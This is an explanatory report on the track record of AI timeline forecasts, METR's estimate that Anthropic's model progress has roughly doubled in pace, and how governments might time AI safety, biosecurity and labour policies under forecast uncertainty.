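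*AI 2027* drew attention partly because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had an earlier forecasting success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* as a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also helped to write *AI 2027*, and few people would still be reading the 2021 essay if it had aged badly. Readers treated the title *AI 2027* as a firmer prediction than the group behind it intended. In January 2026 the group published a correction explaining that its members had never been confident that general AI would arrive in 2027, which is summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

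The scenario's milestones for 2025 were too early. It forecast that the best coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but they scored about ten percentage points lower. The group graded its forecasts for the whole year and found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. By July 2026 the grade had risen to about 75 per cent.

AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months and happen around March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would happen in late October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but the scenario's central premise is that AI speeds up its own development, so a modest shortfall in 2025 is weak evidence of how the later chapters will turn out.

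The group's forecasts moved more than the grades did. *AI 2027* has an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it, arriving in March 2027. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for it was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date to mid-2028, after new measurements from METR and a cut in the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Such a judgement can move a date as much as new data can. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the dates slightly earlier and described the group as "somewhat more confident" because its model and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR published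 results that had almost no chance of occurring under that model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI was already speeding up AI research, the assumption *AI 2027* depends on. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to make a model), records of who had contributed which advances, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's account of this access. METR took no payment, but Anthropic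 gave it free use of its models.

METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the METR team disagreed about the estimate. Most members had come to accept it, even though research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, which are good reasons to expect otherwise.

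This conclusion is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so if the index used to gain ten points a year, it now gains nineteen. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

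The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the data under one method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's second-hand summary, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable analysis choices, and 1.4 when it added models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Naam's simpler explanation for part of the gap is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind and draws level improves faster than the field for a while, even if the field has not sped up.

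The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index, AECI, differs from Epoch AI's, but his best guess was that it includes more coding and more tasks that a model completes in many steps by itself. He would watch AECI more closely because he thinks those skills would let AI speed up its own development. However, a company that sells coding agents is also likely to concentrate on those skills. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this worry about the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, whose jump in scores may have come partly from tuning to internal benchmarks. The jump may also have come from an unusually large model, in which case growth could slow again. METR's data include later models, so a single jump is a weaker explanation now than it was in the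 spring.

METR then guessed that AI itself accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But METR's finding supports the 80% estimate while theirs counts against it, and later forecasts depend more on that estimate than on any other number.

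The most striking but weakest evidence for AI's contribution came from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers very little weight. People had answered quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though there were "signs of life". METR found no obstacle that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the inquiry.

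METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages, which Anthropic then redacted. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Partway through that work, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

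Anthropic's earlier conduct does not fit well with the suspicion that it wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's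 early warning threshold.

METR gave reasons why its estimate might be too high. AECI favours tasks that a computer can check, causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR allowed for, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make growth in any later year look fast by comparison. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again, more automation could raise them further, and AECI had at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

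### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimates to update its forecast dates. It first estimated that AI's contribution alone would put progress at 1.7 times the historical pace. Roughly, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an excess of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, which is added to the original rate of 1. *AI 2027* does not reach such a speed-up until about five months later, around April 2027.

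On the November figure, events were running ahead of *AI 2027*, after earlier running behind it. But the earlier grades of 65 and 75 per cent compared many of the scenario's numbers with reality, while the November figure compares only the speed-up of research at one company. Research can speed up sooner than *AI 2027* expected even if software agents arrive later.

The group's previous forecast, made in August, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November, even in the boldest version of its model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was less impressed by their surprise, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report.

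Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Arrival date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth testing | July or September 2027 |
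| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median was previously about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

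The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company and several start from METR's estimate. The last method also discards every simulated future that does not show a speed-up of 1.7, which removes over 96 per cent of the bold version's futures and leaves those with the most extreme assumptions. That is the correct way to learn from a surprise if METR is right. But if the true acceleration is nearer the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models, the same 80 per cent share gives an AI contribution of only about 1.3 times, and the method has discarded the more likely futures. When the group also required the futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

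Lifland and colleagues admit that they published in haste and could not determine why their model had failed. Until they can, it is hard to know whether to adjust the model or replace it. Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress all along, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mother Jones found that even most people who fear an AI takeover thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

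Later in November, Naam published an objection to what the forecasts measure. He compares *AI 2027*'s original curve with records of real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, and finds the curve more than 100 times too high. OpenAI's horizon on real tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October than the curve did. This comparison is a somewhat unfair way to grade the scenario, because *AI 2027* forecast horizons on METR's scale and warned that real work might be much harder, as Naam acknowledges.

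### Claims about code and jobs

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In September people were still writing much of the world's software. Amodei later said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share of its merged code at over 80 per cent in May 2026, so even there the 90 per cent prediction was at best barely true eight months after its six-month deadline.

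Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis failed more clearly. So did Geoffrey Hinton's forecast in 2016 that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He said people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still employ them and struggle to find enough, and he has conceded that he was wrong about the timing. Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years remains open until 2030.

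These cases suggest that forecasters overestimate adoption and underestimate benchmarks, though the table only partly supports the claim about benchmarks. Panels were too slow on MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and the hard programming problems, and very probably on the time horizon. They were too fast on doctored images, and *AI 2027* was too fast on software repairs. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the forecaster as well as the subject. Panels of generalists tend to predict change too late, unlike people who became known for predicting rapid change.

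The second half of the rule has less evidence behind it. The failed adoption forecasts come mostly from famous people speaking in public, some of whom were selling the product, and no panel with a scoring rule made comparable forecasts. Some adoption has also been very fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at more than $2.5 billion by early 2026. It is more likely that adoption forecasts fail when they assume that a capability is enough by itself. A better image classifier doesn't change the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes talking to patients and doctors and taking legal responsibility.

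AI may progress faster on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model intensively on competition mathematics or programming because each attempt gets a clear mark. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated their recent training on such conditions. Naam makes a similar point about office work, where success is often a matter of opinion. A ministry worried about automated hacking, where an attack either works or does not, should therefore expect capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast more often than a ministry worried about the job market.

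### How wide the errors are

The last section used a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.7 for the arrival date. Steinhardt's MATH question gives a rough check on that figure. The forecasters expected a score of about 50 per cent to take 46 months, but it took ten and a half, less than a quarter of that. With a spread of 0.7, the chance of an arrival that early is under 2 per cent. The spread would have to be about 1.15 for that chance to be one in ten.

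One case is not enough to decide how wide a range to plan for, and this one is famous because it was extreme. But the tournament's averages of 9.7 and 24.6 per cent and the AI Futures model's 4 per cent also suggest that forecasters have been overconfident. An expert panel's stated range is probably too narrow to plan with, and outcomes outside such ranges have mostly come earlier than forecast.

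Selection affects the whole record of past AI forecasts. Tournament question writers choose benchmarks on which models still do badly, because a question about a solved test is pointless. Afterwards, the tests that saw the most progress get more attention and follow-up articles than those that stay difficult for years. Nobody has collected and scored every dated AI forecast from a given year, which would be the proper way to find the typical error.

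Forecasts are also hard to score when a test saturates. Once models solve nearly every task, further improvement hardly changes the score, so a forecast of a high score can look too fast only because the test has no room left to measure progress. The opposite can happen when testers switch to a harder test and the trend restarts from a lower level. METR's tasks were already too short for the best models when FRI's panel question was open, and Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Scoring a forecast for 2028 will require a test that does not yet exist, and the design of that test will partly determine which forecasts are judged correct.

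The only forecasts of general AI that have been settled are those whose predicted date passed without it arriving. In 1965, for example, the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of any work a man can do. The settled forecasts were all too early, as they had to be, because a forecast can be shown to be too late only once general AI arrives. The forty-year shift in Metaculus's median and the three-year shift in Lifland's are changes of opinion, which later evidence may reverse.

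## Choosing a response when the forecast may be wrong

If a panel's forecasts have usually missed in the same direction, officials can correct the next date it forecasts. If they have missed in both directions, officials can keep the date and widen the range around it. A wider range matters more for choosing a measure than for deciding when to start it.

### Correcting the date or widening the range

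In the earlier example, a capability has a median arrival date 36 months away, the forecast has a spread of 0.7, and the measure takes 18 months. If capabilities have arrived, on average, in 60 per cent of the time this panel predicted, the corrected median is 36 × 0.6, or 21.6 months. If finishing a month late is as bad as finishing a month early, officials should finish at the median, so they have to start in 3.6 months, not the 18 months implied by the uncorrected forecast. If finishing a month late is three times as bad, they should have started four and a half months ago, but under the uncorrected forecast they could have waited another four and a half months.

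The correction has to come from the record of similar forecasters. Events ran at about 75 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so a 36-month forecast with that bias becomes 48 months, and officials can wait 30 months before they start. Applying the panels' correction to that forecast would move the date earlier instead of later. A full correction is probably also too large, because the record is short, its results are related, and forecasters learn from their mistakes. For a panel's 36-month forecast, a cautious planner might correct halfway by multiplying by the square root of 0.6, which gives a median of 28 months and a start in about ten.

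Scattered errors call for a different adjustment. If a panel's past forecasts show no bias but their errors have a spread of 0.7, and the panel's stated spread is also 0.7, the combined spread is about 1.0. For officials who start an 18-month measure today, the wider spread raises the chance of finishing too late from 16 to 24 per cent. It also raises the chance that the finished measure goes unused for more than five years, from 13 to 22 per cent. Because both risks rise, no starting date avoids them, and officials do better to pick a measure that they can suspend, extend or drop.

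### From benchmarks to harm

A correction applies only to what the panel forecast. Most scored AI forecasts are about benchmarks, while a health ministry cares about epidemics, and inferring epidemic risk from benchmark results can introduce errors in opposite directions.

In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when the forecast was conditional on a language model matching the best team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

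The experts judged safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. They put the risk there at 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and if the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The study's 1.5 per cent figure comes from a different scenario, so the 0.4 per cent is not a reduction from it.

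Lowering the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points saves at least 850 expected lives a year, which a ministry can compare with the cost of screening. The 0.85-point figure is rough because it is the difference between the medians of separate answers, and the safeguards may not account for all of it. A world that passes such laws may be safer for other reasons too.

A conditional forecast is still usable when the forecast date turns out to be wrong. Most participants expected a model to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Officials who had scheduled DNA screening for the median date would have been more than five years late. If they had tied it to the test result, they would have started that spring.

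Its size can still be wrong, and a later experiment suggests that this one was too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, or about five people and four people. With so few completions, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't support a figure like 27 per cent.

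In one field, forecasters underestimated the models on a written test and overestimated them in the laboratory, most likely because novices lack more than good answers. Handling cells takes practised skill, and a single failed step can ruin weeks of work. Virologists made the worst laboratory forecasts, at 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters made the best, at 8 and 16 per cent. The specialists had been closer on benchmarks, which is a reason not to trust the same group on every question.

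Before they saw the results, these forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. That was also the baseline in the earlier study, whose forecasters had said the risk would be 1.5 per cent under a condition that a model had since met, months before the later forecast. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. After the results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of participants succeeded with language models and 5 per cent without. They therefore expected a fivefold difference in the success rate to raise the risk less than fivefold. Officials should use the track record of benchmark forecasts to adjust the date when they expect a model to reach a benchmark,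 and separately estimate how much reaching it would increase the risk of harm.

### Four kinds of measure

The measures open to a government or developer differ in how much they cost if the forecast fails.

| Kind of measure | Example | Cost if the capability comes late or never | Reversibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret | Companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does | Staff time and some commercial secrets | Easy to stop, but published facts stay public | Weeks or months if voluntary |
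| Preparatory | A testing agency with legal powers that it does not yet use | Public money and idle staff | Fairly easy | Long, but mostly over before the need arises |
| Conditional on a trigger | Stronger security once a model can guide a novice to a weapon | Little beyond regular testing | Easy before the trigger, harder after it | Short only if the safeguards are ready |
| Immediate restriction | A ban on publishing the weights of the best models | Lost products, research and defensive uses | Easy to lift, but nobody recovers the lost time | Days inside a company, often years by statute |

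A low-regret measure has little downside, or is still worthwhile, if the forecast proves wrong. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed a set of such measures in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. AI company employees had asked governments to "pace" AI development. Fist and Khan's group was unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm, so it set five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should barely slow the spread of existing AI. It should have little downside, or be useful, even if AI never automates its own research. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

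The group recommends that companies publish what they know about the automation of AI research, including which tasks AI can do and how far each company has got, but it does not want a law to compel this. It also recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose how they manage the risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even one involving a model they use only internally. The voluntary recommendation is less burdensome but probably weaker. Fist and colleagues think that companies can manage the commercial risk of disclosure, but Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest that companies will withhold a good deal.

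Governments also have a political reason to prepare early. If AI disrupts people's lives while the government has no plan, a backlash may produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. On this view, a government that waits may end up with a worse policy than it could have designed earlier.

Preparatory measures build the ability to act later. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to "prepare to regulate" without yet regulating much. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that it will need some governance and that institutions take a long time to build. Their proposals include powers to gather information, legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute, the capacity to test models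 before release, and standards for protecting model weights. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and companies to face very little burden, which is more plausible for the voluntary tests they propose than for the mandatory ones.

Preparation is valuable because it shortens the lead time of later measures. The audit law takes 30 months from start to finish, including 21 months to pass it and set up the regulator. If the government does that work in advance and then needs one month to bring the law into force, the lead time falls to ten months. Suppose the government wants the audits complete when models reach a time horizon of 40 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an unprepared government has to start when models reach 13 minutes, while a prepared one can wait until they reach 7 hours. If it doubles every seven months, those triggers are two hours and 15 hours. Preparation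 also makes it less important to know the doubling time, because the prepared government's two triggers differ by a factor of two and the unprepared government's by a factor of nine.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they suggest almost anything that slightly improves the odds would be worth its cost. A finance ministry could not use that standard to choose between proposals. Unused powers are also a risk, because a later government may use them for something else.

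A conditional measure takes effect only if a stated event happens. Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. In his main example, the capability is giving advice good enough that someone with a college education but no expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, would have a substantial chance (say, over 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Tests cannot show exactly when a model crosses this line, so the commitment can use a trigger that comes before it.

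People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can all accept this, because anyone who expects it soon also expects safeguards soon, and anyone who expects it late or never expects to pay for little more than tests. A forecast is still needed, because someone has to develop defences against jailbreaks and secure the weights before the trigger. Karnofsky expects companies to schedule that work by predicting their own models' abilities. He also thinks the method is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

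The other difficulty is who declares that a model has met the condition. Anthropic rewrote its own policy of this type in February 2026 for two main reasons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and it had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky supported the rewrite and now considers the earlier specific commitments a mistake, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His 2024 paper had already warned that voluntary commitments would not restrain companies for long. An outside tester with access to the models has less reason to avoid declaring a threshold reached, which is another argument for setting up such testers first.

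Immediate restriction does the most harm if the forecast is wrong, so it needs the strongest case. It is justified when the threatened damage is irreversible, the capability is close, and no slower measure can be ready in time. After the 60 per cent correction, a government that accepts a 5 per cent chance of being late needs protection by month 6.8 instead of month 11.4. Month 6.8 is about 11 months before an 18-month measure is ready. A restriction with an expiry date could cover that gap, so that somebody has to argue for renewing it.

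### Matching the policy to the evidence

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues (April 2026) is about what kind of evidence should trigger each policy. Language models drafted most of it, and it reviews other people's work, so its advice is credible only if its arguments are sound.

The case for planning on short timelines is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators will improvise. If it arrives in 2050, the early spending will still have paid for useful testing capacity and skilled staff. The case against is that money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Early rules can also favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and deter people from attempting inventions, a loss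 nobody can measure. Finally, anyone who points to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

Sarma and colleagues favour measures that do reasonably well no matter when AI arrives. This criterion is enough to justify testing capacity, but it doesn't decide whether to adopt measures that are worth having only if AI comes soon. For those, they want decision-makers to state the assumed timeline and set a point at which to reconsider it.

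They also rank the signals officials might watch. Growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates rank high. The continued improvement of models as computing power and data increase ranks in the middle. Specific dates and forecasts of economic impact rank low. The rankings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and a consistent signal can still predict badly. The shift of forecasts may also be ranked too high, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same METR results.

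Sarma and colleagues conclude from this ranking that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical importance. That is right for a ministry building general expertise, but for an 18-month measure, the difference can determine whether the work is already overdue or can wait.

The study's timing advice depends on the field. Safety policy should follow demonstrated capabilities, so governments need access to models before release. On its own, this advice would make every safeguard that takes a long time to put in place late, but the study also recommends that safety planning assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Together, the two recommendations amount to preparing when a capability is forecast and imposing the costly requirements once it has been demonstrated.

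Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. They prefer triggers that start a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A reassessment suits a capability whose importance nobody can judge in advance. However, it means making the decision after the trigger, which adds a year to the lead time in the audit example.

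For labour policy, they advise waiting for observed effects such as displaced workers and changes in wages. *Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking commentary on how the Federal Reserve should respond to AI, gives reason to doubt that the usual data will show these effects in time. It cites a survey in which economists forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. Their unemployment forecasts hardly differed across the three scenarios, and they expected most of the change in labour force participation to take decades. A government relying on those figures would not learn which scenario it was in until long after it had to decide.

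Studies of particular jobs are not yet conclusive. One by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and their August 2026 update puts it at 19 per cent. Another found the mix of occupations broadly stable. Official estimates can also mislead for years. From 2002 to 2014, every real-time estimate of the gap between American output and its potential was too pessimistic.

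Better capability forecasts would not help a labour ministry much. In the same survey, disagreement about how AI capabilities would affect the economy explained 16 per cent of the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030, about 50 times as much as disagreement about the capabilities themselves. The commentary recommends indicators that should move earlier, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI and the flows of workers between jobs. People used AI in between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent of working hours in late 2024, and experts expect about 18 per cent by 2030.

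RAND's advice still applies, but more narrowly. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits take years to legislate, and that governments must build these "shock absorbers" before workers need them. A government can therefore pass the law based on a forecast and have observed effects trigger the funding, provided it picks an indicator that changes early.

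### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should not use estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, because those estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Extinction through AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

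The estimates also differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of superforecasters put it at almost zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not help either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score if the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, roughly 100,000 are enough, or roughly a thousand if every question concerns an event with a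 true chance below 1 per cent. A tournament about rare events could therefore expose a forecaster who exaggerates them. It still could not show that skill with floods or coups carries over to AI, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger part of the argument.

The published forecasts may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecast of zero if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a higher number.

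Their conclusion also rests on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, as a ban on open models would. They want policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes the aim as resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms.

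In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the 2024 essay, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. Policies should also do some good if the risk is high. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that a stated probability lets others hold the forecaster to account, though only when someone can determine the outcome.

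Casper and colleagues address a different part of the argument, whether weak evidence justifies waiting. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition labelling requirement is a process rule. They argue that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but not the process rules that would improve the evidence. Their 15 proposals include registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

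Casper and colleagues support this with past cases of delay. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and industries later said much the same about acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. They also point out that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. The history is persuasive about motives, but it includes only dangers that proved real, and a fair test would also count false alarms.

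None of this makes the extinction estimates more credible, but the case for process rules does not depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of the 15 proposals without changing their views, which leaves immediate restriction in dispute. They do accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where a track record can show skill. They also ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence clearly in public, so that policymakers can judge whether a forecast is justified well enough.

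## Experiments on stating uncertainty in forecasts

The explanations Narayanan and Kapoor ask for are useful only if people use a forecast better once they know how uncertain it is. Psychologists and economists have tested this for about twenty years, mostly with weather forecasts and official statistics. Some measured trust in the forecast, others the quality of people's decisions, and very few whether anyone acted sooner. One of these outcomes can improve without the others, since a minister may trust a forecast and still delay a bill.

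### Salting roads against ice

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had 51 students at Pennsylvania State University run an imaginary road maintenance company. On each night of a 30-day month, each student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, when the city charged a penalty of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. The students played three months and received real money for one of them.

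All the students saw the same temperature forecasts. Seventeen knew only that the forecasts missed by about 2°F on average. Another 19 also saw each night's standard error, a measure of how far that night's forecast was likely to miss. The other 15 saw the standard error and the probability of freezing.

Suppose the forecast is 34°F and the penalty for leaving roads unsalted in a freeze is 8,000 tokens. If the forecast's standard error is 1°F, the chance of freezing is about 2 per cent and not salting costs 182 tokens on average, so salting is wasteful. If the standard error is 4°F, the chance is 31 per cent and the average cost is 2,468 tokens, so salting is well worth the money. A student who assumes the usual error of 2°F will put the chance at 16 per cent in both cases, and salt both times.

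Students who saw the standard error made choices with higher expected profit and less risk. In the first month, this information explained 45 per cent of the variation in expected profit between students. This fell to 10 per cent in the second month and 6 per cent in the third, when the difference was no longer significant at the usual level. Roulston and colleagues attributed part of the decline to the simulated weather, because the later months had fewer nights on which the standard error would change a sensible player's choice. The students may also have learned from experience. Showing students the probability of freezing as well as the standard error made no significant difference.

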